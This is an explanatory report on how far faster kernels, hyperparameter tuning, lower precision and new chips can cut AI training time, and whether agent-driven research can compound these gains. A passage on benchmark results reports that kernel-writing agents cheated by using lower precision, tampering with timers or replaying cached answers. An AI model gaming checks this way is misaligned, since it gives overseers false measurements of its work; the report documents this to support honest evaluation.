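# Limits on efficiency gains in AI training, and whether automated research can compound them

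## What efficiency gains are and why their limits matter for automated research

An efficiency gain in AI training is a change that lets a developer train a model to the same quality in less computing time. Engineers find such gains by writing faster code for the chips, choosing better settings and inventing better training methods. AI agents, meaning language models that write and run code over many steps with little supervision, now do part of this work. If AI systems can reduce the computing time needed to train AI systems, the time saved might go to more research, which might find more savings, and progress could keep speeding up. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. But some of the gains that agents find today have a clear limit, because a chip can do only so many calculations per second. People disagree about whether such gains can drive a lasting acceleration, and much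 of the disagreement is about which kinds of gain exist and how far each can go.

### How a training run uses its chips

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it returns a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Training means adjusting the parameters until these predictions are good. For each batch of training text, the computer works out the model's predictions, measures their error, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced it, and makes those changes. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. Developers track progress by validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text kept out of training.

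Nearly all of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). Graphics chips, or GPUs, suit this work because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and a big run uses thousands of GPUs. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. Most researchers never write kernels. They describe the model in ordinary code, and a compiler turns that code into kernels and decides how to combine and order them. Researchers choose the hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training starts. These include the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how big a change each step makes.

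A chip's specification lists its peak throughput, the most FLOPs per second it can perform in a given number format. Real runs fall well short of this peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. Utilization, often abbreviated MFU (model FLOPs utilization), is the share of peak throughput that a run turns into useful model arithmetic. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Dan Fu, who leads kernel research at the cloud company, estimates that utilization is often only about 20% for recent large runs such as DeepSeek-V3.

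These quantities fit together in an identity:

training time = FLOPs needed / (number of chips × peak throughput × utilization)

Suppose training a model takes 10²⁴ FLOPs, and a developer has 10,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second and run at 40% utilization. The run takes 250,000 seconds, a little under three days. Doubling utilization to 80% would halve that time, as would a training method that needs half the FLOPs.

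### Three kinds of gain

A throughput gain does the same arithmetic faster, through better kernels, compilers or communication between chips. In the identity, it raises utilization. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in the least time on fixed hardware. One entrant got about 9% more speed by moving to a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the training code runs on.

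A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of a training run. If an operation takes a share p of the running time and a new kernel makes it s times faster, the whole run becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. This is Amdahl's law. If an operation takes a quarter of the running time, making it four times faster speeds up the run by a factor of 1.23, and even an infinitely fast kernel would give only 1.33. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of agents that write kernels, cites a benchmark in which agents' kernels ran several times faster in isolation but sped up the production modules around them by at most 1.25 times.

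A tuning gain comes from better hyperparameters with the method otherwise unchanged. It lowers the FLOPs needed because the model reaches the target loss in fewer steps. In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, sorted the speedrun's records by kind. Its examples of shallow changes include lowering the "logit softcap" from 30 to 15. The softcap limits how extreme the model's raw output scores can get.

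An algorithmic gain also lowers the FLOPs needed, but through a new method. METR's clearest example is Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into parameter changes). It originated in the speedrun, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents can improve training algorithms, classifies a change as tuning if it only adjusts hyperparameters, the numbers that the training algorithm takes as given. A change is algorithmic if it rewrites the algorithm itself, for instance the loss it minimizes or the update it applies. The size of the edit or search doesn't affect the classification.

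Some changes don't fit neatly into one class. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, originally needed so much memory on long texts that utilization would have dropped to almost nothing. Byrnes describes how a 2019 redesign of its attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to earlier ones, reduced the memory load but also somewhat reduced quality. The redesign was a new method, but its benefit was higher utilization. Batch size is a hyperparameter that can affect both terms, since larger batches often keep chips busier but may need more total arithmetic to reach the same loss. Lower-precision number formats raise peak throughput. Better training data reduces the FLOPs needed without changing the algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress, meaning less training compute for the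 same capability, comes from data quality.

### Why agents started with these tasks

A computer can check a kernel in moments by running it, comparing its output with that of a trusted version, and timing it. It can also train a small model for a few minutes and measure the loss. Agents can therefore test each attempt quickly and with little compute, without waiting for a person's opinion. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a system that works this way on kernels. The system profiles a model to see where the time goes, uses Amdahl's law to decide which kernel to optimize first, and puts each new version through five stages of correctness checks. It runs overnight on work that takes experts weeks.

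Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) does something similar for training code. Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, gave an agent a single file containing a small model, its optimizer and its training loop. The agent edits the file, trains for exactly five minutes, checks the validation loss, keeps or discards the change, and starts again, running about 12 experiments an hour. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics told Karpathy that this largely repeated AutoML, an older family of programs that automatically search for better model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments is far more powerful. Karpathy thinks agents can work this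 way on any metric that takes reasonably little compute to evaluate.

The same measurements can serve as training signals. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small language model to improve machine-learning scripts, including NanoGPT. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, and penalised the model for the time each attempt took. On NanoGPT, this earned 85.7% more reward within a fixed time budget than ordinary reinforcement learning. Chi and colleagues also designed their benchmark with such training in mind. They used a graded score because a bare win or loss gives a learning agent little information.

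Being able to measure results quickly does not by itself lead agents to make deep changes. Chi and colleagues gave agents four hours to improve a training algorithm and let them change anything except the evaluation. Of the 263 submissions that changed something, 141 kept the way the model learns the same and adjusted things like hyperparameters, training budgets and checkpointing.

### The argument that the gains run out

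The case against a lasting acceleration starts from this pattern. In numbered form it goes:

1. **The gains are constant factors.** A kernel that makes training 20% faster does so once. Later runs keep the benefit, but they don't get another 20% from the same kernel.
2. **Hardware caps the throughput gains.** Utilization cannot pass 100%, so a run at 40% has headroom of 2.5, the largest factor by which it can still improve.
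3. **Tuning gains dwindle.** Any given method has some best combination of settings. The closer the current settings are to it, the less the next round of search can find.
4. **A process that feeds only on capped gains stops.** The total speed-up cannot exceed the product of the separate headrooms. Once agents have used those up, more agents or smarter ones have nothing left to collect.

Few people hold all four premises in exactly this form. The first two come from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models. Byrnes guesses that low-level optimization might make a hasty first implementation 20 times faster, and that perhaps a threefold speedup remains even after months of work on it. But Byrnes rejects the idea that this kind of optimization yields steady exponential gains, with a factor of 10 after two years and 100 after four. Chi and colleagues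 put the ceiling at the hardware "roofline", the fastest a kernel can run given the limits of the chip's arithmetic and memory.

Tim Dettmers, known for methods that run language models at low numerical precision, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that linear progress takes exponentially growing resources in every field. Part of the reason is that ideas within a field overlap, so a refinement of an earlier idea can be only somewhat better than the original. Dettmers applies this to chips as well. He says GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018 and have since improved through one-off features, such as 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic, whose gains soon run out. He argues that a self-improving AI would face the same diminishing returns, and would fill gaps in what is already possible without setting off a runaway process.

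Economic models also allow for an acceleration that can sustain itself at one point and fade later, as the returns that drive it change. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a growth spurt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives the longest defense of this conclusion in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). Lambert says recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and the loop runs without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction breaks down all of these assumptions, and expects that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

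Much of the friction comes from research itself. Agents are good at lowering a single number such as test loss, while the best researchers watch many metrics at once and get many ideas to work together. Adding more agents in parallel has diminishing returns. Lambert writes that a researcher gets a lot from three or four agents, but only some people get more from thirty or forty, and few could think up 300 tasks a day. People also still decide who gets the computing budget.

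Lambert describes two stages of automation. In the first, agents take over engineering work such as kernels, and GPUs run at higher utilization. These gains become fixed improvements in the speed and scale of a lab's experiments. In the second, agents take over hyperparameters and minor research decisions. Lambert sees no simple third stage, since it would require either coordinating thousands of agents or making discoveries on the scale of a new paradigm. In the same essay, Lambert still predicts that 2026 will feel like a huge step and allows that models could soon stand in for most remote workers.

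### The reply

The first half of the reply is that small gains multiply. Engineers at Google Cloud say that most of their infrastructure improvements are worth less than 1% each, but that a sustained sequence of them adds up to very large returns. Seventy successive gains of 1% double the speed of a system. Karpathy's 20 changes averaged only about half a percent each on the larger model. He expects every leading lab to do the same at scale, using swarms of agents to tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to bigger ones.

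Fu adds that there is still much room for such gains. A run at 20% utilization has room for a fivefold gain before it reaches the limit in premise 2. Fu expects the next order-of-magnitude gain in performance to come from 4-bit training and closer co-design of software and chips. In this half of the reply, Fu accepts that a cap exists but disputes how near it is.

The second half disputes the word "only" in premise 4. If a lab halves the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the extra ones don't have to be about kernels and settings. They can test new optimizers or model designs, where nobody has identified a nearby limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of the feedback loop. Once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same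 chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' models of this loop, even full automation of research doesn't guarantee that the loop sustains itself.

Chi and colleagues accept the hardware cap but don't rule out compounding self-improvement. A better training algorithm gets more capability from the same compute in every later run, including the run that produces the next agent. They argue that if self-improvement does compound, most of the compounding must come from such algorithms. Byrnes goes further and expects a sudden leap to superintelligence, though from a future kind of AI that works differently from language models.

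Lambert grants that infrastructure gains let a lab run more experiments, and the opposing argument starts from the same premise. The two sides disagree about what those experiments will find. Lambert expects agents to become extremely good at optimizing towards goals that researchers have already set, but worries that this won't produce the new paradigms needed for further progress. Karpathy wants the agents to work together as a research community, whereas today's version imitates a single PhD student.

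## How hardware limits the gain from faster kernels and compilers

Byrnes and Fu both accept that hardware caps throughput gains, but Byrnes puts the remaining gain at about threefold and Fu at about fivefold. Some of this can be calculated. A chip's specification gives the shortest time it could take to run a given kernel, and a breakdown of the time spent in a training run shows how much the whole run would gain from faster kernels.

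### The roofline model

A kernel moves numbers between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units, and it does arithmetic on them. A GPU can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace. If a kernel performs F FLOPs and moves B bytes, then

time ≥ max(F / peak throughput, B / memory bandwidth)

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move to or from its memory per second. Dividing F by this minimum time gives the highest speed the kernel can reach:

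attainable speed = min(peak throughput, memory bandwidth × F/B)

A kernel's arithmetic intensity is F/B, the number of FLOPs it performs per byte moved. In the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, a kernel's maximum speed rises in a straight line with arithmetic intensity until it reaches the hardware's peak, then stays flat.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives from Nvidia's specification that one GPU in the GB200 system has a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOPs per second in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives the GPU's memory bandwidth as 8 trillion bytes per second. The ratio is about 313 FLOPs per byte. A kernel that does fewer FLOPs than this for each byte it moves to or from memory is memory-bound on this GPU, and one that does more is compute-bound.

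Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers is compute-bound. Each of the 67 million entries in the result takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 1.1 trillion FLOPs. The chip must read two matrices and write one, at 134 million bytes each, so it moves 403 million bytes and does about 2,700 FLOPs per byte. The arithmetic takes at least 0.44 milliseconds, while moving the data takes at least 0.05 milliseconds. A rewritten kernel that does the same arithmetic in the same format therefore can't take less than 0.44 milliseconds.

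Adding the same two matrices is memory-bound. The chip moves the same 403 million bytes but does only 67 million FLOPs, one for every six bytes. Moving the data still takes 0.05 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time, so even a perfect addition kernel reaches only about 0.05% of peak arithmetic throughput.

Engineers speed up memory-bound work by fusing kernels, which combines several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results stay on the chip. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices and then adds a third to the result. With separate kernels, the multiplication writes its result to memory and the addition reads it back, for a total of 0.49 milliseconds. A fused kernel adds the third matrix while the product is still on the chip. The extra data movement happens during the multiplication, so the addition takes no extra time and the total falls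 to 0.44 milliseconds. Chains of memory-bound operations gain more. Three steps in a row that each read one matrix and write one take 0.10 milliseconds separately and 0.034 fused, about a third of the time. The fused kernel then runs as fast as memory allows, and there is nothing left to fuse.

Compilers do some of this automatically, but the best way to split the work depends on the matrix sizes and the chip. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent system at Meta that searches for good combinations. In one case it fused a matrix multiplication with the normalization step after it, and its kernels ran 1.5 to 2 times faster on production workloads. A human expert might have thought of this fusion, but would have needed long trial and error to find block sizes that keep the data on the chip.

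The roofline model assumes a fixed number of FLOPs, but a better algorithm can reduce that number. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices split into two-by-two blocks with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Using it once cuts the multiplications by an eighth but requires more additions. *FalconGEMM* (2026) turns methods of this family into practical code that can exceed a chip's nominal peak when its speed is calculated from the FLOPs the ordinary method would have needed. This report classes that as an algorithmic gain, although it would appear as a throughput gain in a utilization figure based on the ordinary count. The gain is also modest, since one round of Strassen's method can speed up matrix multiplication by at most a factor of 8/7, or about 14%.

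### Why real runs fall short of the peak

Part of the shortfall comes from power. A chip that keeps all its arithmetic units busy can reach its power or temperature limit and slow its clock, which lowers peak throughput proportionally. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a kernel benchmark from Nvidia, locks the B200 chip's clock at 1,500 MHz to get repeatable timings. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the clock unlocked, and it runs at up to about 1,965 MHz. Peak throughput is about a quarter lower at 1,500 MHz than at 1,965 MHz.

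Moving data between GPUs is slower than moving it to and from a GPU's own memory. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the GPUs must constantly exchange parameters and intermediate results. According to *LatentMoE*, a GB200 chip can send 900 billion bytes per second to its neighbours, about a ninth of what it can move to and from its own memory. Engineers try to overlap these transfers with computation, but this hides only part of the delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that gathering and redistributing parameters adds an overhead of 10–15% on 64 GPUs. If the developer also splits the model's layers into four groups on different GPUs, the groups spend another 15–25% of the time waiting for work at the start and end of each batch. On a 512-GPU cluster, spreading a job over randomly chosen machines can make it two or three times slower.

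Model size also affects how well training uses the hardware. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models, all trained on four H100 GPUs. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, processed the most text per second but used the chips poorly, because each kernel had too little work relative to the fixed time needed to launch it. Utilization was higher for mid-sized models but fell at 6 billion parameters. Utilization measured on a small model is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much room a large one has to improve.

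Finally, long runs crash and restart, and faster kernels can't recover the lost time. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open model with 501 billion parameters. Utilization was 21% while the main training phase was running steadily. Averaged over the whole phase with interruptions included, it was 18%, about a seventh lower.

### Utilization and headroom in recent runs

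To calculate utilization, developers count the FLOPs the model needs per token (a word or word fragment), multiply by the tokens processed per second, and divide by peak throughput. The usual count for a Transformer is

FLOPs per token ≈ 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × text length

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* explains that the 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and about four more operations to work out the corrections. The other term covers attention. For a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens, *Format-Aware Fusion* calculates a total of 58 billion FLOPs per token. A GB200 chip could therefore process at most about 43,000 tokens per second in BF16, so one that processes 17,300 reaches 40% of that limit.

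The count leaves out recomputation. Many runs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which keeps the chips busy without raising utilization.

A bigger complication is that utilization depends on which peak is used. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports training DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100 chips at 368 trillion FLOPs per second per chip. That is 37% of the H100's BF16 peak of 989 trillion. But the run did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the H100's peak is twice as high. Utilization against that peak is 19%, close to Fu's 20% for the same model. Headroom is 2.7x by the first calculation and 5.4x by the second, so the choice of peak alone could account for much of the difference between Byrnes's and Fu's estimates. Some operations stay in 16 bits even in such a run, so the true limit is between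 the two.

Many papers calculate utilization against the BF16 peak even for runs in lower precision, so that results are comparable. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) does so and states that the resulting percentage isn't utilization of the 8-bit peak. The 1,048 trillion FLOPs per second that the Megatron Core paper reports for DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 chips is 42% of the BF16 peak.

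These two papers also used easier conditions than occur in practice. Both trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, called experts. The Megatron Core runs forced tokens to spread evenly across the experts, and the Olmo-core runs assigned tokens at random. A model that learns its own routing may send too many tokens to one expert, and the chips running the other experts then have to wait.

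Reported utilization tends to be lower for full training runs. Utilization was 13.7% in a later phase of Beam's training. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports medians of 18.7% to 20.7% for two small Turkish models on up to 400 H100s. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%, which some older runs reached. Google's 2022 PaLM paper, which introduced the measure, reported 46% for PaLM and 21% for the earlier GPT-3. Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Utilization hasn't climbed steadily, because each new chip and model design brings new bottlenecks that engineers have to overcome to regain earlier levels. The companies with the strongest models rarely publish their figures.

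A run at 40% utilization has a headroom of 2.5 only if utilization can reach 100%. If the practical maximum is 70%, the headroom is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

| Run | Utilization | Headroom to 100% | Headroom to 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam, later phase | 13.7% | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| Beam, main phase with interruptions | 18% | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Mecellem, 4-billion-parameter model | 18.7% | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 on H100 (BF16 peak) | 37% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
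| DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 (BF16 peak) | 42% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| PaLM (2022) | 46% | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The 70% figure is a reasonable assumption. By the *Hitchhiker's Guide*'s figures, communication and waiting leave 64% to 77% of the time for arithmetic, even if every kernel is perfect. Better scheduling can hide some of those losses, so 70% isn't a strict limit.

These figures imply that the throughput of a large run can still increase by a factor of 1.5 to 7, but most of that gain is available only to runs that are now inefficient. The gain is worth a lot of money, but it is less than one order of magnitude.

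### Why reported speed-ups are often larger

Papers on kernel-writing agents regularly report speed-ups of 10 times or more, which exceed this cap usually because the original code was slow. A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one. If a reference program runs at 2% of the hardware limit and an agent's kernel runs at 40%, the kernel is 20 times faster and could still become up to 2.5 times faster. The same kernel is only about 1.1 times faster than a library that already reaches 36%.

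*CUDA-L2* (2025), an example of the tougher comparison, used reinforcement learning to write Nvidia A100 kernels for matrix multiplication, an operation that Nvidia's engineers have been optimizing for years. Its kernels ran an average of 22% faster than PyTorch's standard function and 11.4% faster than Nvidia's best self-tuning library across 1,000 matrix sizes.

To get around this problem, Lin and colleagues built SOL-ExecBench, a set of 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. Each problem has a "speed of light" bound, which is the time a perfect kernel would need on a B200 GPU. Their software traces the model code and counts the FLOPs and bytes, assuming ideal fusion. It then applies the roofline model, which sets the bound at the arithmetic time or the memory time, whichever is longer. For example, one problem multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It must move 126 million bytes,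 which takes 0.016 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so the bound is 0.06.

When Nvidia's researchers ran their own agents on the benchmark, a kernel's speed-up over the PyTorch reference had almost no correlation (0.10) with how far it still was from the bound. Some kernels were 10 times faster than the reference but still more than 10 times slower than the bound. Among kernels with a threefold speed-up, some had closed less than a fifth of the gap to the bound and others more than four fifths.

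Some large speed-ups aren't real. Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of their agents' submissions for cheating. The most common trick was doing the arithmetic in lower precision than the task specified. Other submissions tampered with the timer, or saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed run. Qu and colleagues mention a stricter re-test of KernelBench, an older benchmark, in which the best model's speed-up dropped from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than the code they replaced.

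### How close the best kernels are to the limit

SOL-ExecBench scores a kernel by how much of the gap between a baseline and the bound it closes. If the baseline takes time T_b, the kernel T_k and a perfect kernel T_SOL, then

score = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Nvidia's agents produced the baseline by optimizing each problem, but they could only use PyTorch and standard Python packages.

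In November 2026, kernels from CompoundingKernel, a system built at Amazon, led three of the benchmark's four public rankings. On the 209 problems in those rankings, they were on average 4.40 times faster than the baseline. Across all 235 problems, they were 11.2 times faster than code from PyTorch's compiler. Much of the difference arises because the compiler's code is about half as fast as the baseline.

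The speedup still available depends on the type of problem. A perfect kernel would be about 10 times faster than the baseline on single operations and on fused groups of operations, and about 38 times faster on problems with low-precision arithmetic. Dividing these limits by the speedup CompoundingKernel achieved gives the further speedup possible.

| Problems | Average score | Speed-up over baseline | Speed-up of a perfect kernel | Remaining headroom |
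| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single operations | 0.82 | 4.04 | about 10 | about 2.5 |
| Fused operations | 0.82 | 3.62 | about 10 | about 2.8 |
| Low precision | 0.91 | 9.19 | about 38 | about 4.1 |

The low-precision kernels have the best score but also the most room to improve, because their baseline was so slow that closing 80% or 90% of the gap still leaves them far from the bound. Other teams beat CompoundingKernel on more than half of the individual problems, so the best known kernels are somewhat nearer the bound than CompoundingKernel's. The bound may also be too strict, because it assumes that data movement and arithmetic overlap perfectly. Lin and colleagues note that a simple roofline can also overstate achievable performance when the chip's fast on-chip storage can't hold all the data the kernel needs to reuse.

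In CompoundingKernel, a language model directs the search for each problem, choosing an earlier kernel to build on and giving each agent one change to try. More than a thousand agents worked at once. Progress slowed sharply: 73–85% of the total improvement in score for each group of problems came in the first 15% of the running time, and the first 2% of the kernels tested brought 81% of the gain. Some of this slowdown comes from how the team used its agents, since many of the later attempts went to hard problems with little left to gain.

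The search could also get past apparent plateaus by developing designs that were slower at first. On one low-precision problem, the system started with a kernel 9.7 times faster than the baseline and replaced part of it with a new design. The resulting kernel was only 1.5 times faster than the baseline. Two attempts later, the new design was 14 times faster, and its descendants eventually reached 27.4 times. The best kernel that didn't descend from the slow one reached 24.9 times. In the four such cases that Qu and colleagues describe in detail, the kernels developed from a slower one ended up 10–31% faster than the alternatives, though the search had mostly stopped working on those alternatives.

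Qu and colleagues think the speed of reliable measurement, not the number of agents, limited the search. Early on, agents queued for GPUs that were only about 13% busy, because each agent reserved a GPU while compiling code on an ordinary processor. Moving compilation elsewhere, together with several other fixes, raised the number of kernels tested per hour by 3.6 times. In a separate test, the language model directing the search beat a simple fixed rule on 35 of 38 problems in the same amount of time, because it got through 2.4 times as many correct attempts. When the number of attempts was held equal, it won on 15 and lost on 23. The team hasn't yet tested the explanation directly by varying the number of agents. If the explanation is right, a shortage of test hardware will limit the gain from adding agents well before the kernels reach the roofline.

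Compiler developers are responding to the same constraint. Ian Barber, who works on compilers at Meta, writes in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (2026) that compilers used to speed up the code, and now they also need to speed up agents' search for faster code. The developers of the TVM compiler are building checkers for memory access and synchronization so that agents can find errors with little effort. Together AI built a framework that uses calculations to rule out poor configurations before agents spend time on them. The company also found that a library of expert knowledge made its agents' results 25–31% worse in the same amount of time. Qu and colleagues similarly had their agents read reference material, and saw no benefit.

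### From a faster kernel to a faster run

Amdahl's law limits what a faster kernel is worth to a training run. If the kernel's share of the running time is p and it becomes s times faster, the fraction of the running time saved is

saving = p × (1 − 1/s)

However large s becomes, the saving can't exceed p.

The best-known production example is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. Google used it to find better ways of splitting a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. The resulting kernel was 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so Gemini models slightly sped up the training of their successors.

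We can use the two figures to estimate p, the share of the run that kernel took. With s = 1.23, the factor 1 − 1/s is 0.187, so p = 0.01/0.187, or about 5%. If Google meant that the kernel took 23% less time, p is slightly lower, at 4.3%. Rounding in the 1% matters more, since a true saving anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% would put p between 3% and 8%. On the central estimate, removing the kernel entirely would have saved about 5% of the training time, so however long agents worked on it, their total saving would be at most about five times the saving from their first success.

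A larger speed-up requires improving many kernels. If the parts of a run take shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the running time, and become s₁, s₂ and so on times faster, the new running time as a fraction of the old is p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + …, and the unimproved parts soon dominate. Suppose kernels take up three quarters of a run, and communication and waiting the rest. If every kernel became 2.5 times faster, the run would take 0.75/2.5 + 0.25 = 0.55 of its old time, a speed-up of 1.8. Communication and waiting would then take up 45% of the run, so the next round of kernel improvements would speed it up by less.

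AlphaEvolve also found a way of assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the engineering time for kernel optimization from weeks to days. This lets engineers reach the hardware limit sooner on each new chip and makes it worthwhile to optimize kernels that were once too minor to justify the work, but it doesn't raise the limit.

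Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from a year later, adds uses in chip design, data storage and caching but has no new figure for Gemini's training time. The largest training gains it lists come from other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran its models of forces between atoms about four times as fast. These companies may well have started from less optimized code than Google's. If Klarna's doubling came from higher throughput alone, its hardware utilization was at most 50% before, and a second doubling would be possible only if it had started at 25% or less.

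## How lower precision and new chips shift the hardware limit

The headroom figures above are based on a fixed peak throughput. Developers can raise that peak by training with lower-precision numbers or moving to a newer chip. Either step opens a new gap between the throughput the code achieves and what the hardware allows, and engineers can again gain throughput by narrowing it. This weakens the premise that throughput gains come only once, though less than it first appears.

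### Shorter numbers

Storing each number in 8 bits instead of BF16's 16 lets the same memory bandwidth carry twice as many numbers per second. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are also smaller and use less power, so a chip can hold more of them. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) call low precision a proven way to get two or four times the throughput from the same power and chip area.

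The table gives peak throughput per GPU in quadrillions of FLOPs per second, calculated from Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 and GB300 and its Vera Rubin datasheet, which marks the Rubin figures as preliminary. Nvidia says Rubin, its newest data-center GPU, is in full production.

| GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

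On the GB200, peak speed doubles each time the number of bits per value halves. The later chips break this pattern because Nvidia's designers chose to favor short formats. On the GB300, they raised the 4-bit peak by half, left the 8-bit and 16-bit peaks unchanged, and cut the peak for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, by more than 95%.

Storing numbers in fewer bits makes them less precise. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, which Nvidia published in 2025, describes a 4-bit format whose only values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which multiplies these values to fit the block's range. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the scale factor is 0.005 and the chip stores 0.03 as 6. A value of 0.012 in the same block becomes 2.4, which the chip rounds to 2. That converts back to 0.010, which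 is a sixth too small.

If rounding errors lean in one direction, they build up over a long training run. Nvidia's method therefore rounds at random when it calculates the corrections to the model's parameters. For example, it would have a 60% chance of rounding 2.4 down to 2 and a 40% chance of rounding it up to 3, so the average result is still 2.4.

### What 4-bit training costs and gains

Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this format and compared it with an 8-bit run. The 4-bit model's validation loss was less than 1% higher for most of training and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. It almost matched the 8-bit model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% against 62.62%), but scored about three points lower on coding. The researchers still kept 16% of the main matrix layers in BF16 and all of the attention arithmetic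 in higher precision. When they put all of the main matrix layers in 4 bits, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best techniques from several later methods. After 1 trillion tokens, training loss was less than 1.2% higher than with BF16 for an 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With the earlier Nvidia method, these gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, respectively. The 8-billion-parameter model still diverged when every layer was in 4 bits, but only after 300 billion tokens.

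Late failures like this are a problem for agents that depend on quick tests. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. At 40% utilization, a GB200 chip processes 17,300 tokens per second, so 300 billion tokens take nearly 5,000 GPU-hours. An agent therefore can't check a 4-bit training method as quickly as it can check a kernel.

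Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles a chip's peak speed but speeds up training by less. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports results for a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100 chips. With the software of December 2024, the 16-bit run (in BF16) reached 54% of its peak and the 8-bit run reached 39.5% of its peak. Since the 8-bit peak is twice as high, the 8-bit run was 2 × 39.5/54 = 1.46 times as fast. Energy use per token fell by a similar factor, from 3.63 to 2.46 joules.

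The best public evidence on 4-bit training comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Nvidia reports that its 4-bit runs on GB200 chips were up to 1.4 times as fast as its 8-bit runs one round earlier, though part of that gain came from other software improvements. By Amdahl's law, if the whole 1.4-times speedup came from 4-bit arithmetic halving the time of every operation that used it, those operations would have taken up 57% of the 8-bit run.

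A run can therefore get faster while its utilization falls. Nvidia reports that its early GB200 training runs on Llama 3.1 405B reached up to 1,960 trillion FLOPs per second per chip, or 39% of the 8-bit peak. A 4-bit run 1.4 times as fast would reach about 2,700 trillion, only 27% of the 4-bit peak. The speedup available from reaching full utilization would grow from 2.6 times to 3.6 times.

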